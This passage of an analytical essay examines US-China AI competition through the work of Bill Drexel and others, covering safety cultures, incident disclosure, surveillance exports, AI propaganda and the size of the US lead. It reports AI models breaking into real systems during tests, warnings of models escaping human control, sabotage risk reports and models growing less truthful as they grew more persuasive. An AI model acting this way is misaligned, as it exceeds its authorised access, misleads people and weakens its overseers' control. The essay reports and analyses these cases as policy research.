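The other objection was that China trails the United States, so the most capable and therefore riskiest systems are American. Drexel and Kelley replied that advanced models are easy to steal or copy and to strip of their safety features, and that clever tinkering can bring out dangerous abilities their developers never expected. They also noted that China's technology industry excels at adapting other people's inventions.

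Copying spreads known dangers, and a copy without safeguards may be worse than the original. But copying is a weaker reason to expect new dangers to begin in China, because those should appear first wherever the most capable models are, and the most capable models are still American.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, also complicate the question of where a catastrophe would begin. Chinese ones accounted for 17.1 percent of global downloads over the past year, overtaking American ones, at 15.8 percent, according to research that the news site Phoenix cites in *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) ("China fits AI with a 'safety valve'"). If a hospital in Brazil runs a Chinese model and it fails, the failure begins in Brazil, where Chinese censors can't hide it. Official cover-up, which dominates Drexel and Kelley's history, would then not be a factor, though the developer's safety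 culture would still matter.

### Chinese safety policy since 2023

Kelley asked in the 2023 interview whether China's support for international AI standards was all for show. She and Drexel knew of only a few people in China warning about AI, and couldn't tell how much influence they had. Sheehan's 2024 account suggests they had more influence than it seemed. Wen Gao, who had once briefed the Party's Politburo on AI, coauthored a 2021 paper warning that a self-improving AI would be catastrophic unless people took sufficient countermeasures. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, signed international warnings about extreme risks in 2023.

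In July 2024 the Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials often use it for censorship, so Sheehan looked at where the clause appeared in the document. It was in a passage on disaster prevention, near food, drug and biological safety, while AI-generated content was in a separate section. He concluded that the leaders meant large threats to the public. But he also found that Chinese AI companies published little safety research compared with American ones, and that Chinese policy advisers often repeated an old Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

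In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association is a coalition of existing institutions centered on Tsinghua University, and its main job is to represent China abroad. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found no sign that it was set up to test advanced models itself. Some of its members do run tests, including on whether models would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of that work is sometimes unclear. Singer and colleagues thought the government probably backed the association mostly to take part in global discussions, though the experts involved seemed genuinely worried. Kelley's suspicion was therefore partly right as of mid-2025.

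The government has gone further in 2026. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reported that it had produced nearly 200 key AI standards by August, but that count doesn't show how many concern catastrophic risk. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that worry researchers at the American company Anthropic.

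On November 3 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. It also said developers and operators should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative, as Phoenix reported. Of all the Chinese measures, a duty to disclose incidents would do the most to counter disaster amnesia, but it is still only a plan. The business outlet Caixin noted the next day in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to accelerate work on comprehensive AI legislation") that China still has no single national AI law. Even if companies disclose incidents to regulators, the regulators may keep them secret from everyone else.

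Two weeks later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the bluntest official warning so far, an essay under the name Qing Yuan titled *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals contrary to human expectations and even threaten human survival. It called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The journal's website repeated the warning on November 27 in a shorter piece, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

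According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that the essay doesn't call for slowing AI down and that some may read it as the journal's own view. The essay is hard to reconcile with a picture of Chinese leaders who see no downside to technology. But it fits the older picture in one respect, because Qing Yuan doesn't identify any accident or failure in China, while mentioning deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems and flaws in widely used open models, all from 2026.

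### Safety doubts at American labs

The most alarming AI incidents of 2026, in which models broke into real systems during tests, came to light in America. An OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 evaluations and found three break-ins by its model Claude. Phoenix presented both incidents as a reason for China to regulate.

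In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the three routes to catastrophe that Anthropic set out in its August 2026 risk report: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

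In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios story *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The story drew on more than two dozen sources with direct knowledge of the systems, who described fears and internal debates rather than a catastrophe.

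All this looks bad for American labs partly because outsiders can see it. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had taken part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents inside their companies might go rogue. If employees at a Chinese lab had similar fears, a reporter would find it much harder to get two dozen of them to talk. The lack of similar reports from China could mean safer labs, less capable models or better censorship, and Drexel and Kelley would be right not to trust it as a sign of safety.

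Openness helps a country respond to AI failures, but an open country can still face as much danger as a closed one if it has more failures to handle. Suppose that over a decade American developers have ten serious failures and the country contains nine, while Chinese developers have three and China contains two. Each country has had one catastrophe, even though China failed to contain a third of its failures and America only a tenth. These numbers are invented, but Drexel and Kelley need estimates like them. To show that the danger is greatest in China, they have to show that China's disadvantage in handling failures outweighs America's lead in building the systems most likely to cause them.

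They never made that calculation, but they partly conceded the point near the end of the article, where they wrote that the United States "confronts a high risk of costly failures" because of its leading role in new AI capabilities. They urged American companies and the government to do more about safety. Judging by the evidence of 2026, a dangerous new kind of AI failure seems more likely to begin in an American lab. If the same failure began in China, there is good reason to fear that the world would hear about it later.

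### Monitoring, restrictions and plans for spillover

Drexel and Kelley wanted the United States to monitor safety at advanced AI labs around the world and to make contingency plans for failures that cross borders. They pointed out that the United States already watches for accidents at Chinese biological labs, nuclear reactors and space facilities. An AI lab is harder to watch, because satellite images can show a damaged reactor but not whether a training run in a data center is dangerous or ordinary. Useful warning would have to come from intercepted communications, people inside the lab or the Chinese government.

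They also proposed tighter limits on the commercial flow of easily weaponized AI research to China, including through joint ventures and Chinese investment. In the interview Drexel called restrictions on advanced chips a step in the same direction, though "nothing's foolproof". Such limits could keep some dangerous capabilities out of Chinese labs for a while, but they would not make the models those labs already have any safer. A badly written rule could also block safety research.

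The article also recommends promoting global safety standards. Drexel doubted that China would follow them without solid verification, but Kelley thought other countries could at least use them to measure China's behavior.

Planning for spillover is the most useful of these proposals because it doesn't depend on being right about China. A plan for isolating infected networks or checking a suspect model works whether the trouble starts in Shenzhen or San Francisco. Washington and Beijing took a small step toward such a plan in September 2026, when their leaders agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Phoenix. A timely warning from China will depend on how soon someone in a lab or provincial office dares to report the problem to Beijing.

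## AI-enabled repression and the contest between the United States and China

Much of the harm Drexel fears from AI in authoritarian states would be deliberate rather than accidental. Software that helps the police find and jail a dissident is working as its owners intend, and better safety testing would only make it more reliable. Drexel worked on repression before turning to accidents. After his year in China, he and Klon Kitchen argued in Defense One that American AI research should leave the country because it was fueling repression there.

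### The market for repression

Drexel explains the growth of techno-authoritarianism largely in economic terms. In *Promethean Rivalry*, which CNAS published in April 2025, he writes that the Chinese government is by far the biggest customer for techno-authoritarian tools, so it largely decides what companies develop. Its orders give those companies a captive market at home, and they increasingly sell abroad too, through the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of China's Belt and Road program.

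The history of China's security industry fits this account. The abstract of a 2022 article in *The China Journal*, included in NYCU's *Additional readings*, describes how the government opened the industry to private companies, which adapted foreign technology and later introduced their own. By the late 2000s, the biggest surveillance companies dominated both government contracts and exports.

AI makes these tools more valuable because it reduces the labor needed to watch people. A police force with 50,000 cameras and one officer for every ten of them would need 15,000 officers to cover three shifts a day. Face-recognition software can search all the footage for a particular person. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) identifies four features that such systems share: they take in huge amounts of data, reach conclusions nobody can inspect, make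 decisions automatically and operate without human involvement. With people removed from the process, the state no longer depends on officials who might have hesitated to carry out an order.

At least 80 countries have adopted Chinese police and surveillance technology, according to CNAS's *The Dangers of the Global Spread of China's Digital Authoritarianism*. DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road* (2026) describes how China has moved beyond selling cables and telecom networks and, since 2023, has increasingly offered AI governance, technical standards, training and online platforms.

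The number of buyers of Chinese equipment doesn't show that it made them more repressive, since a government that already wanted to watch its opponents could have bought cameras elsewhere. Some buyers are also democracies. CEPA's *Watch Out Russia and China, AI Is a Threat* mentions India using facial recognition to locate protesters, and Drexel names India as an indispensable partner against Chinese AI.

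American companies have also helped build China's surveillance system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Web of Dependencies* traces their role from online platforms to hardware, and finds that several complied with Chinese censorship and surveillance demands. An article in Lawfare adds that American venture capital has funded companies with ties to the system. Drexel calls American companies historically "indispensable" to it. That may have been true at first, but Chinese surveillance companies have had strong technology of their own for well over a decade, so an American withdrawal would accomplish less now.

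### AI-written propaganda

In February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT, Drexel and Withers wrote about AI propaganda in *Generative AI could be an authoritarian breakthrough in brainwashing*, published in The Hill. They expected the worst effects inside autocracies, whose people receive far more propaganda than Americans do. Most commentators were worried about Chinese and Russian propaganda aimed at Americans. Drexel and Withers pointed out that China and Russia have many propaganda agencies, with budgets of billions of dollars a year. They expected competition among these agencies to improve the tools, which China would then export.

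Later experiments support part of this. According to a Stanford HAI summary, researchers found that even GPT-3, a 2020 model, could write propaganda that persuaded Americans. Butler Eagle's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* describes two larger studies from late 2025. One, in *Science*, tested 19 models on nearly 80,000 people and found that models became less truthful as they became more persuasive. They often persuaded people by overwhelming them with claims. The other, in *Nature*, found that chatbots were more persuasive than television advertising.

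The experiments measured the opinions of people in democracies after they had read an article or talked to a chatbot. They didn't measure obedience after years of propaganda, so the results don't amount to brainwashing. An autocrat can repeat a message for years and silence anyone who contradicts it, which should make persuasion easier. But people who know that the state controls the chatbot may distrust it. Researchers would find it very hard to run a similar trial in China, so the claim that matters most to Drexel and Withers remains largely untested.

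There is better evidence that Chinese companies are building the tools. Gigax reports in *Vanderbilt Researchers Warn* that Vanderbilt University researchers studied documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, and found that it had profiled thousands of American political leaders. An op-ed in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) argued that such tools are erasing the line between surveillance and persuasion, because a company can use the data it gathers on a person to choose what to tell them. The profiles are evidence of what GoLaxy was preparing to do, but they do not show whether it changed anyone's mind.

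Unlike Drexel and Withers, CEPA expects authoritarian governments to struggle to control generative AI. It predicted that China's rule binding AI to "core socialist values" would limit the country's technical progress. That prediction looks weak now that Chinese models trail American ones by only months. CEPA's broader point is stronger, because censors who can delete a banned article can't read every answer a chatbot might give.

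Drexel and Withers wanted American companies to stop publishing the details of their best models and Washington to restrict exports of the models themselves. They singled out openly available models from Meta and Hugging Face as useful to propagandists. This advice soon became outdated, because Chinese labs now publish the most capable open-weight models and a propaganda office in Beijing doesn't need Meta's. Their proposal to invest in countering propaganda, including inside autocracies, has held up better because it doesn't depend on keeping the technology secret.

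### The four domains of *Promethean Rivalry*

By 2025 Drexel had made repression one part of a larger argument. He compared AI to nuclear weapons and space travel, which brought the superpowers prestige and moral problems as well as military power. He examined four areas in which AI might have similarly large effects, and rated each by how much influence the United States and China have and how likely they are to cooperate.

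| Domain | Some of the issues | US-China influence | Potential for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict norms | Autonomous weapons, moral judgment in automated war | Medium | Low |
| State power | Surveillance, censorship, predictive policing | High | Negligible |
| Emerging bioethics | Genetic engineering, reproductive selection, military biotechnology | High | Low |
| Catastrophic risks | AI in high-risk fields, loss of control, export of safety cultures | Medium | Medium-low |

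The United States and China have only medium influence over conflict norms because less advanced countries can easily adapt AI tools for the battlefield. On state power, Drexel sees no incentive for the two governments to cooperate, since China wants tools that the United States ought to oppose. He also thinks American strategy is weakest here, because China knows what it wants from AI in government and the United States has mostly reacted.

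Drexel's remedy is techno-democracy, the use of digital technology to strengthen democratic government and individual freedom. He proposed a President's Council on Artificial Intelligence to work out what techno-democracy should mean, and an innovation fund shared with like-minded countries. The fund's annual budget would equal 15 percent of what China is estimated to spend each year buying techno-authoritarian tools.

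Money alone wouldn't reproduce China's advantage, though, because Chinese companies have a customer that knows what it wants and keeps buying. A democratic fund could pay for a promising tool for public consultation or for tracking government spending, but the tool would probably disappear if no government bought it.

### The case for a wider lead

Drexel argues that AI's effects in these domains require the superpowers to cooperate, but that China is unlikely to do so. "Even near-equal AI capabilities between the superpowers become hazardous," he said in the announcement from CNAS (2025). If the two countries are nearly equal, neither can risk holding back, so both will lower their standards. He therefore concludes that the United States should extend its lead as far as possible.

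A lead might help by giving a country time for safety work. Suppose a new model needs six months of this work before anyone can use it responsibly. A country a year ahead can do the work and still be first, but a country three months ahead has to choose between safety and first place.

If the United States uses six months of a one-year lead to work on safety, its lead shrinks to six months. Drexel's argument therefore needs a rule for when to stop widening the lead and start using it, but his recommendations don't include one.

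Drexel and Kelley argued earlier that an ambitious challenger takes more risks than an established leader. If so, a wider American lead could make American labs more careful but Chinese labs more reckless. Drexel considers China's safety culture the greatest source of catastrophic risk, so he has to account for the second effect too.

How the lead grows also matters. If China stays six months behind and American labs reach a dangerous capability in June instead of December, China will reach it in December instead of the following June. The lead is no wider, and both countries face the danger six months sooner. Chip restrictions are different because they are meant to slow China down. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the China technology specialist Kyle Chan says the restrictions limit Chinese labs in the near term, but have also driven China to try to reproduce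 the whole semiconductor industry at home.

*The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*, a review in the Washington Examiner, agrees with Drexel that direct cooperation on catastrophic risks, autonomous weapons and genetic engineering has been an illusion, but still favors remaining open to it. The September 2026 agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents is a small exception to this pessimism, in the area where Drexel's table gives cooperation the best chance.

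### Talking less about risk

*Promethean Rivalry* also describes America's focus on catastrophic risk as counterproductive. Drexel writes that developing countries are skeptical of the American emphasis on existential risk, and that some fear safety rules will keep them from using AI fully. China encourages that fear and offers a more optimistic vision of AI. If those countries choose Chinese AI as a result, they also get what Drexel considers a more dangerous safety culture. He thinks spreading American AI may therefore do more for safety than limited agreements with Beijing.

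This seems to conflict with *Catalyzing Crisis*, in which Drexel and Withers had tried ten months earlier to make national security officials pay more attention to AI catastrophes. The two positions are compatible if *Catalyzing Crisis* concerns what Washington does at home and the later position concerns what it says abroad. Drexel still wanted diplomacy on AI safety, for instance, but discreetly.

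That is a reasonable way to sell AI to a government that needs better hospitals, but it works less well for planning against disasters that cross borders, because Kenya or Indonesia can't prepare for a failure that American diplomats prefer not to mention. The contrast between American pessimism and Chinese optimism about AI has also faded. By November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal was warning that AI could threaten human survival.

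### Three models of competition

Drexel changed his emphasis in June 2026 in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, which distinguished three ideas about how the rivalry will determine AI's values. He complained that Washington thinks almost entirely about "breakaway dominance", the idea that the country that masters AI first gains so much power that its values spread by themselves, as British institutions did with the Industrial Revolution.

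He now thought such a lead unlikely for either country. It would require a breakthrough that the winner could defend. He wrote that even many optimistic researchers had come to doubt a "takeoff", in which an AI system improves itself faster than people could. China could also catch up quickly, with labs only months behind at a fraction of the cost. He noted that America's nuclear monopoly after 1945 had lasted only four years.

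The second model is "encoded values", the idea that technologies carry the ethics of the people who make them. Drexel's main example is the internet, which American engineers designed to resist central control but China turned into a tool of surveillance and censorship. He concludes that a country has to work at putting its values into AI and keeping them there. He again calls for a presidential council or a congressional commission, this time modeled on George W. Bush's council on bioethics.

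However, if China could strip American values out of the internet, other countries may be able to strip Chinese values out of Chinese AI. Anyone with the skill and computing power can retrain an open-weight model. Many users won't, so the original values will still reach a lot of people. But those people may have chosen the model for its price rather than its values, and an inspiring vision of democratic AI would do little about price. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, told Brookings that some American companies are uncomfortable with Chinese open models but use them because they cost 5 percent as much as American ones.

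Drexel calls the third model "emergent control regimes", meaning rules and institutions that rivals build up over time. His example is President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. The speech laid the foundation for the International Atomic Energy Agency, made the United States look responsible, and drew the Soviet Union into an expensive contest to build reactors for other countries. Drexel wants AI diplomacy that likewise both limits a danger and gains an advantage, but he dismisses meetings of scientists and joint US-Chinese testing of models as idealistic.

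His position changed most on this subject. In 2025 he rated the prospects for cooperation on autonomous weapons and genetic engineering as low, but in 2026 he named both as fields where international controls might plausibly emerge. He was still not optimistic about Beijing, and some of the controls he has in mind could begin among allies. But in 2025 he told the United States to pursue "decisive technical superiority", and a year later he warned that cheap authoritarian AI could beat slightly better American products around the world.

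### The size of the lead

Most estimates of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only their owners can run. This is an imperfect way to compare China with the United States, but the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The research group Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models.

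The gap is wider on some tests. In October 2026, Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag across 17 benchmarks of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, so the private results may be more reliable. All these figures exclude the stronger models that American companies haven't released.

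All of this supports Drexel's claim that China is months behind rather than years. His doubts about takeoff have held up less well. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

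If AI progress doubles in speed, a country three months behind the frontier is missing as much progress as a six-month lag would have meant at the old pace. If the best models also speed up research the most, the company that has them could keep extending its lead, which is how breakaway dominance would begin.

It hasn't happened yet. A doubling at one company is far from a runaway process, and Chinese labs can use AI for research too. After this acceleration had begun, Raschka still found a gap of only about three months. But lasting dominance looks less unlikely than it did when Drexel wrote in June. Such dominance would come from models that companies keep for their own research, so protecting those models from theft would matter more than how many countries buy American AI.

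### Doubts about the race

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that talk of an arms race excuses the hasty use of military AI. They cite a *Politico* article by Drexel and Kelley on China's AI plans as an example of the thinking they oppose.

Their counterexample is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found the study of technological risk. During the nuclear arms race, Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths per million people a year, a risk similar to those people accept in ordinary life, and that designers should aim for a thousandth of that. He also thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure a risk and let the public and its representatives decide whether to accept it.

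Khlaaf and West add that hurried adoption could weaken the United States against China. Commercial models give an enemy new ways to attack, such as tampering with their training data, and military systems that use those models are open to the same attacks. This is their most useful point against Drexel because it accepts the goal of staying ahead of China. They are less convincing when they treat the abilities of advanced AI as mostly hype, given how well models have since performed in hacking tests.

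The Brookings discussion raises a different doubt, about whether the two countries want the same thing. Chan says American labs are fixated on artificial general intelligence, while China mostly wants to put AI to work in factories, hospitals and government offices. Edelman thinks the idea of a race is more deeply rooted in Chinese policy, and that in America it is closer to a rationalization for things people already wanted to do. Skepticism about the race extends beyond critics of a hard line on China. In *Innovation in the Crosshairs*, de La Bruyère (2025) told a Senate committee that China is winning the technology competition "because it isn't racing", and that the United States can't recover by racing.

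Drexel answered the safety advocates in *Promethean Rivalry*, writing that the competition for dominance is "unavoidably already underway, with no better feasible alternatives." He is right that one country can't end a rivalry by describing it differently. But Washington can decide which systems to test and how long to wait before using them. The United States and the Soviet Union made their nuclear agreements during an arms race, and Drexel now cites that diplomacy as a model.
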